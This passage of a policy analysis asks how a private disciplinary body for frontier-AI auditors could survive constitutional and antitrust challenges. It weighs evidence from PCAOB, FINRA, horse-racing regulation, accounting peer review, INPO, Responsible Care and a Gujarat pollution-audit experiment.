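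The Authority's website listed more than 3,300 rulings by June 2026. One was against a veterinarian who had left two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer. The Authority's investigators searched the trailer, and he received a $5,000 fine and a 14-month ban. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to review it.

Duncan also pointed out that a person who settles never reaches the FTC. Small AI evaluators would probably settle most cases, so an agency that reviewed only final decisions would see little of the disciplinary body's work. It would be better to require the agency's approval for settlements that suspend or bar an auditor.

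The Sixth Circuit reasoned that the FTC can control enforcement through its power over rules, for instance by limiting searches or guaranteeing a full hearing. The Fifth Circuit replied that an agency cannot use a rule to override Congress's choice of which body is in charge. Its best example was that the act lets the Authority ask a court for an injunction and gives the FTC no part in that decision, before or afterward. On fines and suspensions, the Sixth Circuit's view seems more reasonable, since the FTC can reexamine the facts and change the penalty.

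The Fifth Circuit has put its ruling on hold, so the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority still enforces its rules in most of the country. Several states that lost in the Sixth Circuit asked the Supreme Court in May to hear their case, according to the docket of *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Authority's *Certificate of Compliance* (2026) dates its response to August 28. By early October the Court had apparently not announced whether it would hear the case.

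### What an AI body would need

The Authority had defended itself by pointing to FINRA, but the Fifth Circuit found that the SEC has much more control over FINRA than the FTC has over the Authority. The SEC can investigate brokers and sue them itself. It can also take over the enforcement of a FINRA rule, remove a FINRA director for cause, or end FINRA's role. The FTC has none of these powers in horse racing. The court said it was not deciding whether FINRA is constitutional.

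This matters for the "auditor of auditors", the nonprofit that Brundage and colleagues propose. Government approval of its standards should satisfy the courts on rulemaking. But if the law required auditors to hold the nonprofit's accreditation and the nonprofit could revoke it alone, the Fifth Circuit would probably object. Congress could avoid the problem by letting an agency stop or take over any case, and these powers would be easy to write into a new law. An auditor based in Austin could bring its challenge in the Fifth Circuit, so a national scheme should satisfy that court too.

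Under the FRONTIER Act, a government official would grant and revoke auditors' licenses, so the problem mostly doesn't arise. It also doesn't arise for SAFA, the developers' planned body, as long as SAFA has no legal power. It would arise if Congress later required auditors of frontier developers to have SAFA's approval without giving any agency control over SAFA's decisions.

States have their own versions of the rule. In 1997 the Texas Supreme Court struck down a law that let a private foundation charge cotton growers for a campaign against the boll weevil, a cotton-eating beetle, because the legislature had set too few limits on the foundation's power. A state that wants a private association to license its AI auditors would have to check its own constitution.

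#### Are the directors federal officers?

Critics of private regulators also rely on the Constitution's Appointments Clause, under which the president, a court or the head of a department must appoint federal officers. Gulf Coast Racing, which joined the horse racing litigation, argued that the Authority's directors are such officers because they exercise federal power. The Fifth Circuit disagreed, holding that the Authority is private because it was set up under Delaware law and chooses its own directors.

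The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that this test uses the wrong criterion. In Cato's view, someone who makes binding federal rules is a federal officer whatever their organization is called; otherwise Congress could avoid the Constitution by setting up companies. Zac Morgan (2026) of the Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free markets, makes the same objection to FINRA and concludes that a FINRA for frontier AI would also be unconstitutional.

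Morgan's conclusion goes further than the courts have. But if the Supreme Court accepted the argument about horse racing, an AI body with similar powers might be left with no lawful directors, and auditors it had punished could challenge their sanctions. Having the supervising agency appoint the directors from the start would remove most of that risk.

The PCAOB already works this way, and in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) the Supreme Court had to decide who could dismiss its members. The PCAOB had criticized the work of Beckstead and Watts, a small Nevada accounting firm, and begun investigating it. The firm and a nonprofit, the Free Enterprise Fund, argued that the board was unconstitutional. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC could remove a board member only for serious misconduct or failure to do the job, and everyone in the case assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners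 only for good cause.

By five votes to four, the Court held that two layers of protection from removal left the president with too little control over people who enforce federal law. It struck down the limits on the SEC's power to remove PCAOB board members, upheld the SEC's power to appoint them, and left the rest of the PCAOB in place. The SEC can now dismiss a board member without giving a reason, so an AI body built on this model would be legally secure but could lose its leaders whenever the government changed.

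### May competitors decide who can audit?

A disciplinary body with no government power has to comply with antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans businesses from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and anyone harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses.

*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) began when the exchange told its members to cut the private telephone lines connecting them to Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer who was not a member. It refused to tell him why. Without the lines, he could not get prices or trade quickly enough to compete. The Supreme Court held that the exchange had violated antitrust law. The exchange might have been able to justify excluding Silver as part of its duty to police its members, but not without giving him notice of the charges and a chance to answer them.

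The Court later limited this reasoning. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), it held that a cooperative of office-supply stores had not acted illegally merely by expelling a member without a hearing. A court should weigh such an expulsion's harms to competition against its benefits, unless the cooperative has market power or controls something that competitors need.

Developers control access to unreleased models, which every frontier auditor needs. If SAFA's founders agreed to deal only with auditors on their list, a rejected auditor could argue that competing buyers had colluded to exclude it from the market. The developers would have a respectable defense, since an auditor with poor security could leak a dangerous model. A court would probably weigh that security benefit against the harm to competition rather than condemn the list automatically, and would want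 to know whether the criteria were published and whether the auditor had a chance to respond. The legal risk would be lower if SAFA only published its assessments and each developer decided for itself which auditors to use.

A list controlled by the leading audit firms would look worse, because those firms would directly gain the rejected firm's clients. A standards body faced a similar problem in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). An executive of a company that made boiler safety devices sat on one of the society's committees. He helped produce an official letter that cast doubt on a new competitor's device, and his company's salespeople used the letter against the competitor. The Supreme Court held the society liable even though the society had not approved the scheme. An AI association could face the same liability if an auditor on one of its committees helped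 discredit a rival's methods.

#### When the board belongs to a state

States can restrict competition in ways that private companies can't, and state bodies acting under state policy are often exempt from federal antitrust law. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court limited that exemption. Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists. After non-dentists began whitening teeth and charging less, the board sent them and their suppliers at least 47 letters telling them to stop.

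The Court held, six to three, that a board controlled by people active in the occupation it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must not be active in the same market and must have the power to veto or change the board's decisions. The supervisor must also review the substance of those decisions, because a power to intervene that is never used does not count as active supervision.

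Suppose a state created a five-member board to license AI auditors and gave three seats to senior people at large audit firms. If the board rejected small evaluators, it could face an antitrust suit unless a state official had reviewed those decisions. California's registry should avoid this problem because government employees run it. The California Board of Accountancy has eight public members and seven licensed accountants, so accountants are a minority, but a court might still ask whether they control the board in practice.

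#### Does the White House's approval protect the developers?

Competitors have already attacked the companies' cooperation. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported. Gomez has an obvious interest in rules that don't favor his larger rivals, but many of the people who won the antitrust cases above had a similar interest.

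The Trump administration has been friendlier, but neither its reported request for joint standards nor the September accord exempts the companies from antitrust law. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up gasoline prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their plan. The Supreme Court held that informal approval was no defense. A later administration or an excluded auditor could sue over cooperation that this White House encouraged.

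The companies have safer options. They can describe their plan to the Justice Department in advance and ask whether it would object, and the department publishes its answers. A 2004 law also limits antitrust damages against standards organizations that notify the government, but only if they are open, balance different interests, and provide due process and appeals. The law does not protect the companies taking part. SAFA's founders would probably have to give up some control over it for it to qualify.

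### The controls compared

The table compares two federal models, a state board, and a body modeled on SAFA's reported plan, which would have no government role. The California Board of Accountancy is the example of a state board, though state boards vary.

| Control | PCAOB | FINRA | California Board of Accountancy | Industry body with no government role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | SEC approves them | SEC approves most and can change them | State officials review them | The body decides |
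| Budget | SEC approves it | FINRA's board sets it; the SEC reviews rules on fees | Part of the state budget | The body decides |
| Choice of directors | SEC | Members elect some; the board chooses others | Governor and legislative leaders | Founders or members |
| Removal of directors | SEC, without giving a reason | SEC, for cause | Whoever appointed them, for cause | Founders or members |
| Public reporting | Annual report; parts of inspection reports | Annual financial report; disciplinary decisions | Open meetings; disciplinary decisions | Whatever it chooses |
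| Review of sanctions | SEC, then a federal appeals court | SEC, then a federal appeals court | State courts | Lawsuits under contract, antitrust or, in some states, fair-procedure law |
| Funding | Compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers | Members' fees, plus fines | License fees | Founders or members |
| Industry seats | Two of five members must be current or former CPAs; all work full-time | Fewer than the public seats | Seven of 15 | No legal limit |

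A majority of public seats protects the public less than it appears to. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn of "composition drift". Public directors' interests can change until the board no longer puts the public first, even though the number of public seats stays the same. For example, a professor might join an AI body with no ties to developers and two years later depend on one of them for the computing power her laboratory needs. The body should check directors' interests every year and publish them.

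Conflict-of-interest rules can also help a body survive a court challenge. In the horse racing case, the challengers complained that self-interested people were regulating their competitors, which was the problem in *Carter Coal*. The Fifth Circuit rejected this because the act bars people with a financial interest in the horses, officers of industry groups, and their close relatives from the Authority's board. The challengers had relied on directors' biographies and had no evidence of actual conflicts. A law for AI could bar anyone who owns shares in a developer or works for an audit firm from the body's board.

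#### Who should pay?

Demis Hassabis's plan for a standards body would have industry pay for testing, because the work needs expensive experts and computing power (Claims Journal (2026)). The Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* adds that member fees would free the body from depending on Congress for annual funding.

Nguyen and colleagues are more worried about industry money. They compare it to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated their debt. They want separate organizations to define what counts as safe, build testing tools, and carry out the tests. They would let developers pay for the tools, but they want no money from any AI company to go to the people who write the standards.

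Refusing industry money would remove an obvious source of pressure, but someone else would have to fund the standards every year, and legislators and donors can attach conditions too. The PCAOB's funding rules suggest a workable compromise. The law makes companies pay it a fee, so they can't cut off its money when they dislike a rule. The PCAOB must also spend the fines it collects on scholarships for accounting students, so it doesn't profit from punishing people. An AI body could combine compulsory fees with a ban on keeping fines.

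Even compulsory fees cause disputes. The Horseracing Authority first charged tracks partly according to their prize money. Churchill Downs sued over a bill of roughly $2 million, and in April 2026 a federal judge ruled the formula arbitrary. The Authority now charges for each horse that starts a race. An AI body would face a similar dispute over whether to charge by a developer's revenue, its computing power or the number of models it releases, so the legislature should choose the formula itself.

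Funding agreements can also be used to secure access. Nguyen and colleagues want developers to sign a single agreement committing them to several years of both funding and access, including access to models they use only internally, so that they cannot quietly withdraw either. This would help a body that inspects auditors as much as one that tests models, because its inspectors may need to repeat a disputed test.

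#### Who hears complaints about the body?

In September 2026 Churchill Downs sent the FTC a four-page letter asking it to review the Authority's governance, transparency and technology controls (Tupikova, 2026, *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*). The company had already fought the Authority over fees and is hardly neutral, but it could complain to a government agency. An auditor unhappy with SAFA could complain only to SAFA or the companies that founded it, or go to court.

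Nguyen and colleagues would also reserve seats for allied governments and public interest groups. They expect governments in Europe and Asia to distrust an American body that AI companies pay for. A body that several governments trusted might spare auditors from needing separate credentials for each country. But representing more interests could make it harder to agree on a standard.

### The price of supervision

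Supporters of the FINRA model, such as a contributor to Lawfare, argue that financial regulators have refined supervised self-regulation for nearly a century. Another Lawfare article reported that by July 2026 the White House was reviewing a proposal for an AI version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Under the proposal, the body would have reported to the SEC. The SEC has more experience supervising private regulators than any other American agency, but it has none in judging tests for biological weapons. It could probably spot an unfair hearing, but it might simply accept the body's judgment on whether a test was competent, in which case an auditor would gain little by appealing.

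Supervision also tends to grow. The Cato Institute described in August 2026 how Congress expanded the SEC's power over private securities regulators in 1975, after gaps appeared in their work. The SEC gained more say over their rules and disciplinary cases, and also influenced them through informal pressure. A private body for AI auditors that began under light government supervision could similarly end up following an agency's wishes even where the law let the body decide for itself. That would make it clearer who is responsible for its decisions, but would reduce the speed and independence that made a private body attractive.

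#### The PCAOB under political pressure

The PCAOB shows how exposed a supervised body can be to changes of administration. The SEC replaced the entire board in 2017 and 2018, early in President Trump's first term. In 2021, a few months after President Biden took office, the SEC removed the chair, William Duhnke. In July 2025, with Trump back in office, the next chair, Erica Williams, resigned at the request of SEC chairman Paul Atkins, and the SEC invited applications for all five seats.

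Project 2025, a set of conservative policy proposals for a new administration, went further and called for abolishing both the PCAOB and FINRA and moving their work to the SEC. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. Supporters thought that the board duplicated the SEC's work and cost too much. Opponents feared that the SEC would lose experienced inspectors because it pays less than the board. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its procedure, found that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and the final law left it out. Congress could try again in an ordinary bill.

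A government can weaken a body without abolishing it. In February 2025, soon after the change of administration, the PCAOB withdrew rules that would have made large audit firms publish more about their staffing and workloads. The SEC later approved a smaller PCAOB budget for 2026. None of this proves that politics decided any disciplinary case, but an auditor under investigation could reasonably hope that a new board would be more lenient.

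AI is at least as political as accounting. The Straits Times reports that Trump has dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes". Officials who agreed with him could leave seats empty on a disciplinary body for AI auditors, refuse to approve its standards, or overturn its sanctions. Officials with the opposite view might push the body to punish an auditor for clearing a model they disliked.

Congress can't protect the directors completely, because *Free Enterprise Fund* limits how many layers of protection from removal they may have. But Congress could make interference harder to hide by requiring the agency to publish its reasons whenever it reverses a disciplinary decision or removes a director. Compulsory fees would also make it harder to cut the body's funding, unless the agency had to approve its budget every year. A fixed minimum budget for inspections might help.

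#### Deadlines

Government approval takes time. The PCAOB adopted a new standard on audit firms' quality controls in May 2024, and the SEC approved it that September. Firms were supposed to comply by December 2025, but the PCAOB postponed the date by a year. Such a delay would be much more serious in AI, where a new standard could be obsolete before anyone had to follow it.

The horse racing act gives the FTC 60 days after publishing a proposed rule to approve or reject it, and a similar deadline would suit AI auditing. If the agency missed the deadline and the standard took effect automatically, a private body would have made a binding rule that no official had approved, and an auditor punished under it would have a good constitutional argument against the punishment. It would be safer for Congress to let the body publish a new standard immediately as advice, but discipline auditors for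 ignoring it only after the agency has approved it.

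## Does professional discipline improve audits?

California may not open its registry of AI auditors until 2029, so evidence on whether such schemes work has to come from older fields. Accounting offers the most evidence, because the United States replaced self-regulation with a statutory body in the early 2000s and researchers could compare the two. Outside inspection seems to have improved the audits of listed companies, but it is much harder to show how much of the improvement came from the threat of punishment. The most convincing study is a randomized experiment with pollution auditors in India, which changed who chose, paid and rechecked the auditors but left the official penalties unchanged.

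Accounting researchers usually can't observe whether an audit was good, so they count things that tend to go with good audits. One is the going-concern opinion, an auditor's warning that a client may not survive another year. Clients dislike these warnings, so an auditor who issues more of them is probably less afraid of losing business. But the auditor might instead be more afraid of being blamed if a client fails.

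### Accountants reviewing accountants

After accounting scandals in the 1970s, the American Institute of CPAs required member firms that audited public companies to have a peer review every three years. Each firm picked its own reviewer, usually another audit firm. The reviewer read manuals, interviewed staff, checked the files of some audits, and gave the firm a clean, "modified" or "adverse" opinion. A Public Oversight Board watched over the system, but the profession paid for it.

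Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the auditors*, collected 1,982 of these reviews from 1997 to 2007. Reviewers gave a clean opinion in 96.8 percent of them and an adverse opinion in only ten reviews, yet nearly half of the clean reports listed at least one significant weakness. Firms that received a bad opinion were more likely to choose a different reviewer next time. A reviewer who wanted repeat business therefore had the same reason to be lenient as an auditor who wants to keep a client.

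In the most embarrassing review, which Lennox and Pittman recount, Deloitte & Touche gave Arthur Andersen a clean report in December 2001, shortly before Andersen admitted shredding documents from its work for Enron. By then the institute had withdrawn funding from the Public Oversight Board in a dispute over the board's authority. The board voted to dissolve itself in January 2002, after the SEC's chairman announced plans for a new body without consulting it.

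Peer reviews were still informative, even though almost every firm passed. Hilary and Lennox found in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation* that audit firms gained clients after clean opinions and lost them after bad ones. Lennox and Pittman also cite research that used data from an insurer of audit firms and linked bad opinions to overworked staff and risky clients. Even the PCAOB seems to have trusted the reviews enough to inspect firms with bad opinions sooner. Of the firms it inspected in 2004 that already had a peer review, 12 percent had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3 percent in 2005 and none in later years.

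According to a research review published by LSE, a London university, reviewers were more likely to give a bad opinion to a direct competitor. They may have understood a competitor's work better, or they may have wanted its clients. It is hard to tell from the research how much each explanation matters, and the same doubt would arise if a panel of AI auditors judged a rival.

Peer review would probably work less well for frontier AI. Three specialist firms would have to review one another in a circle, and each would know that writing a harsh report could lead to receiving one. Clients might also react differently. A listed company has some reason to want a respected auditor, because its investors and lenders read the accounts. A developer that wants an easy audit might choose an auditor because a review found it lax, unless insurers or regulators refuse to accept that auditor's work.

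### Inspectors from outside

The PCAOB chooses and employs its own inspectors, so an audit firm can't replace one it dislikes. But the peer reviewers they replaced were practicing partners and managers who knew current methods. The PCAOB's early inspectors had an average of 12 years' experience in public accounting but had left it, and critics quoted by Lennox and Pittman thought the board had given up knowledge to gain the appearance of independence. This loss of expertise would be worse in AI auditing, because an evaluator who stops testing models falls behind within months.

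DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Those that left had been worse than those that stayed. They were more likely to have avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and their peer review and inspection reports were more severe. Their former clients then received more going-concern opinions from their new auditors, which DeFond and Lennox take as a sign of better auditing. They conclude that inspections raised audit quality by giving bad auditors a reason to leave.

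This is plausible, but the act also changed many other things, including the duties of company managers and audit committees. A new auditor may also be more cautious with a client it doesn't know. And a regulator can tolerate losing bad auditors only if better ones have room for their clients. Accounting still had hundreds of firms, but frontier AI has few specialist evaluators who could take over.

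#### Inspected and uninspected auditors abroad

A better comparison comes from outside the United States. Foreign companies that list their shares in New York need an auditor registered with the PCAOB, but some governments blocked its inspectors. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors in countries that blocked inspections. The inspectable auditors issued more going-concern opinions and reported more serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings.

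All these companies faced the same American securities laws, so differences between them are easier to attribute to inspection than differences between the years before and after 2002. But countries that exclude foreign inspectors may differ in other ways, such as how independent their auditors are from the state.

*Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) examines whether PCAOB inspections affect audits that the board doesn't oversee. It covers companies in 55 countries that had no American listing but used auditors registered with the board. These companies' audits improved after the board first inspected the auditor, beyond any effect of expecting an inspection. The audit firms had apparently changed how they worked in general, not just on the audits an inspector might review.

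That result is encouraging for AI, because many of an evaluator's jobs will fall outside any one law. California's registry, for example, covers audits of developers' controls but probably not model testing. If a body inspected an evaluator's audits of those controls, the evaluator might also test models more carefully. But this spillover depends on the two kinds of work sharing methods. An accountant audits two companies in much the same way, while reviewing a developer's safety records has little in common with trying to get a model to design a pathogen.

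#### Better audits, less information

The same reform may have left clients knowing less about their auditors. Lennox and Pittman examined 545 PCAOB inspection reports and found that audit firms neither gained nor lost market share based on the reports' contents. This seems to be because PCAOB reports, unlike the earlier peer reviews, give no overall grade and omit criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems in time.

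Without a grade, the number of faults in an inspection report is a poor guide to audit quality. Inspectors look at more audits in bigger firms, so they report more faults there, and a reader who only counted faults would conclude that the largest firms did the worst work. In the period Lennox and Pittman studied, the 22 reports on firms with at least 100 listed clients contained an average of 10.5 faults each, while the 157 reports on firms with a single listed client averaged about 0.5.

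Lennox and Pittman didn't find that audits got worse. An inspection can improve a firm's work even if no client reads the report. Another study they cite found that the faults in PCAOB reports, unlike peer review opinions, matched problems in clients' earnings. Private criticism may help, because firms can admit a weakness without making it public. But secrecy would be harder to defend for AI auditors if the professional body relied on insurers and government purchasers to act on its findings, because they would need at least a grade and the reasons for it.

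Two decades of inspections haven't made bad audits rare. The PCAOB reported that in 39 percent of the audits it examined in 2024, down from 46 percent a year earlier, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. At the four largest firms, the figure was about 20 percent. The board picks riskier audits to inspect, so these aren't estimates for the whole profession.

None of this research isolates the effect of sanctions. The PCAOB can bar an auditor, but it inspects many more firms than it punishes, and a firm that corrects its methods after an inspection may fear a later penalty, be embarrassed, or agree with the inspector. The safer inference for someone designing a body to oversee AI auditors is that regular inspection by an outsider with the power to punish helps. That inference does not extend to a body like California's registry, which investigates complaints but does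 no routine inspections.

### Leaked lists and shared answers

Inspection works only if the firm can't prepare the chosen files in advance. In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked for the PCAOB on its inspections of KPMG. He brought confidential documents and told his new superiors which audits the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. The board had recently found serious faults in about half of the KPMG audits it sampled, and the firm badly wanted better results.

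A PCAOB employee who hoped for a job at KPMG then gave the firm further lists of audits due for inspection. In 2016 KPMG staff used one of these lists to review finished audits and improve the files before the inspectors came. The scheme ended in 2017 when a partner learned that her audit was on a list and reported it. KPMG informed the regulators and dismissed several partners. The SEC fined the firm $50 million in 2019, and prosecutors charged six people, although courts later overturned some of the convictions.

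An insider exposed the scheme, as insiders expose many bad audits. The inspectors had only seen KPMG's results get better. This makes it hard to judge an inspection program by its pass rate, since a firm can raise that rate by cheating as well as by improving its audits.

A body for AI auditors would be even more exposed to this kind of leak, because many of its inspectors would probably come from the few organizations it oversees and hope to return. Banning inspectors from moving directly to a firm they inspected would help, but would make them harder to recruit. The field is also small enough to allow a remedy that accounting never had, which is to inspect every audit. If an evaluator does only four frontier audits a year, the body can inspect all four, so a leaked list of planned inspections would be useless. The body should also require auditors to store dated copies of their records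 with a third party as they work, so that later alterations are obvious.

#### Cheating on ethics exams

The SEC's case against KPMG also covered cheating on internal training tests. Staff shared answers, and some altered a number in a web link to lower the score needed to pass. A few passed with less than a quarter of their answers correct. Some tests were on subjects the SEC had ordered KPMG to teach as part of an earlier settlement.

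The KPMG fine did not stop cheating at other firms. At Ernst & Young, 49 auditors obtained or shared answers to an ethics exam that accountants take for their licenses, and hundreds of others cheated on continuing education courses. The cheating continued until 2021, two years after the fine. Ernst & Young also failed to tell the SEC what it knew when the agency asked, and in 2022 it paid $100 million. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million after more than 500 people there had shared answers. In June 2025 the board fined the Dutch firms of Deloitte, PwC and Ernst & Young a total of $8.5 million over similar conduct.

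The fines show that regulators can find and punish this behavior, but they also suggest that a large penalty against one firm did little to deter the others, at least from something as easy and common as sharing test answers. The lesson for AI auditors is that a multiple-choice test that staff take alone at their desks is a weak credential, especially now that they could ask an AI model for the answers. A supervised exercise in which candidates have to break the safeguards of a real system would be more expensive but much harder to fake.

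### A code without penalties

The chemical industry tried self-regulation with almost no punishment. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant killed thousands in Bhopal, India, in 1984, the public tended to blame the whole industry. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, started a program called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result.

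A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the program in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

King and Lenox studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, using a federal database in which factories must report their toxic emissions. They followed 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was and compared each facility with others of the same size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the program began, members improved no faster than other companies, and by some measures more slowly.

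The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on firms that joined or left partway through, and most members had belonged from the start. Members may also have reported their emissions more honestly, which would make them look dirtier. Toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so the program may have put pressure on members and non-members alike.

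King and Lenox attribute the result to opportunism. If nobody checks, a poor performer can join for the reputation and leave the work to others. Membership then hides poor performers, because the public can no longer tell companies apart by how they respond to criticism. The association later added outside certification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful programs have an outside threat to discipline members and often use third parties to check compliance.

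An association of AI auditors with a good code and no inspections could have the same problem. Auditors with the weakest methods might gain the most from joining, and a developer could cite its auditor's membership as proof of rigor. The problem would also be harder to detect. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required factories to publish their emissions, but there is no public record of how often AI auditors' findings turn out to be wrong.

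#### The regulator behind the nuclear industry

American nuclear operators have a private body with a much better reputation, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. INPO sends experienced staff, many from other companies' plants, to examine and grade each plant. It discusses the grades with the companies' chief executives but doesn't publish them. The grades can affect what a company pays for insurance.

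INPO's influence depends partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that can shut down a plant. The political scientist Joseph Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox, who rely on Rees's history of INPO, report that INPO has twice given the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

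INPO had criticized the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly told the company's directors that management was failing, and the top two executives soon left. INPO's private criticism became effective once the plant was losing money every day it stayed shut.

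Rees judged the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. But every US nuclear operator joined, so there are no US reactors outside INPO for comparison, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in the same years. Neither body noticed that acid was corroding the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio until workers found a large cavity in 2002.

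King and Lenox add that INPO may have had an easier task than Responsible Care because it had fewer members and because regulation limited competition among them. A body for AI auditors would also have few members, but regulation would not limit their competition in the same way. Nuclear operators that sold power to captive customers lost nothing by helping one another, whereas an evaluator competing with two others for five clients might not want to share a testing method that wins it business.

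### Dismissed and then rehired

Discipline can also fail with individual professionals. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) assembled the records of about 1.2 million Americans registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. They counted only the more serious entries as misconduct, such as criminal offenses, regulatory offenses and disputes that the customer won or settled. By that definition, about 7 percent of advisers had a record of misconduct.

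Employers did react to misconduct, and about half of the advisers who committed it had left their jobs by the next year, compared with 19 percent of other advisers. But 44 percent of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry again within a year. They tended to move to firms that paid less, employed more people with similar records, and were less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct. About a third of the advisers with records were repeat offenders, and an adviser with a record was five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

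FINRA publishes these records, but Egan and colleagues think that some firms in effect specialize in customers who don't know the records exist. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary households, and in counties with many elderly people and few college graduates.

The data cover only reported misconduct and don't measure how many advisers stayed honest because they feared losing their careers, so the study doesn't show that FINRA's discipline is useless. Advisers were more likely to leave the industry after misconduct, but many offenders stayed in business despite dismissal by an employer and a public record.

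Unlike retired savers, AI developers can easily understand a disciplinary record, but this may make the problem worse. A developer might deliberately hire a lenient auditor, whereas households usually hire dishonest advisers by mistake. Misconduct among advisers clustered in particular firms, so a disciplinary body should look closely at any audit firm that hires several people with disciplinary records.

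### An experiment with pollution auditors

The Indian state of Gujarat has required outside audits of its more polluting factories since 1996. An auditor visits each factory three times a year, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays its auditor, as AI developers do.

On paper, Gujarat's professional discipline was fairly strict. Audit teams needed specified degrees, had to renew their certificates every two years, and could audit no more than 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could take away the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports and void the auditor's reports on other plants.

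The threat of discipline didn't make pollution audits reliable in Gujarat, India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that plants, auditors and officials all described the audit reports as unreliable. Many audits cost less than the measurements alone would have, so some auditors had presumably made the numbers up. The regulator hardly looked at the reports because it didn't believe them, so it had little chance of catching these auditors.

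Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants in and around two cities to a new audit system for two years. The table compares these plants with the rest. The last two rows give the share of smoke-particle readings that were between 75 and 100 percent of the legal limit.

| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
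| Who paid | The plant | A central fund |
| Average fee | About 24,000 rupees ($480) | 45,000 rupees ($900) |
| Rechecks that counted for the auditor | None | A random 20 percent of readings |
| Extra pay for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Possible loss of certificate | Yes | Yes |
| Auditors' particle readings just inside the limit | 73 percent | 39 percent |
| Independent readings just inside the limit | 19 percent | 14 percent |

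Staff from engineering colleges did the rechecks, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. The colleges could not compete for the audits they checked. Near the end of the experiment, the staff also took measurements at ordinary plants so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported that a pollutant was within its limit in about 29 percent of readings. The new system cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Better auditors moving into the new system can't explain the result, because audit firms that worked for both groups of plants in the same year reported more pollution under the new system.

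About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system were also polluting less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The largest cuts seem to have come from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. In the year before the study, the regulator had disconnected the utilities of about one plant in ten. The share of readings within the legal limit rose only slightly, and the increase could be due to chance.

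#### Which change mattered?

Auditors in both groups risked losing their certificates, so formal penalties alone can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence that how auditors are paid and rechecked may matter as much as how they are punished. Auditors have much less reason to lie when they earn the same whatever they report and the client can't replace them.

But the threat of punishment may still have mattered in the experiment. Rechecks made false reports much more likely to be discovered, and auditors may have told the truth partly because the existing threat of losing their certificates had become believable. In the first year, nobody had told them what would happen if their readings turned out to be wrong. The higher fee could also have made them more afraid of losing their certificates, since a certificate is worth more when the work pays better.

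Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. They found two clues about the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution jumped in the new system when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at ordinary plants, perhaps because they thought rechecks might spread. Neither clue comes from random assignment, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

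They also argue that each part depends on the others. Without rechecks, a randomly assigned auditor could keep the fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe from the plant. If plants could still choose their auditors, rechecks would have to counteract the incentive to win business by being lenient. And at the old price, a randomly assigned auditor's fee would not have covered the cost of the measurements.

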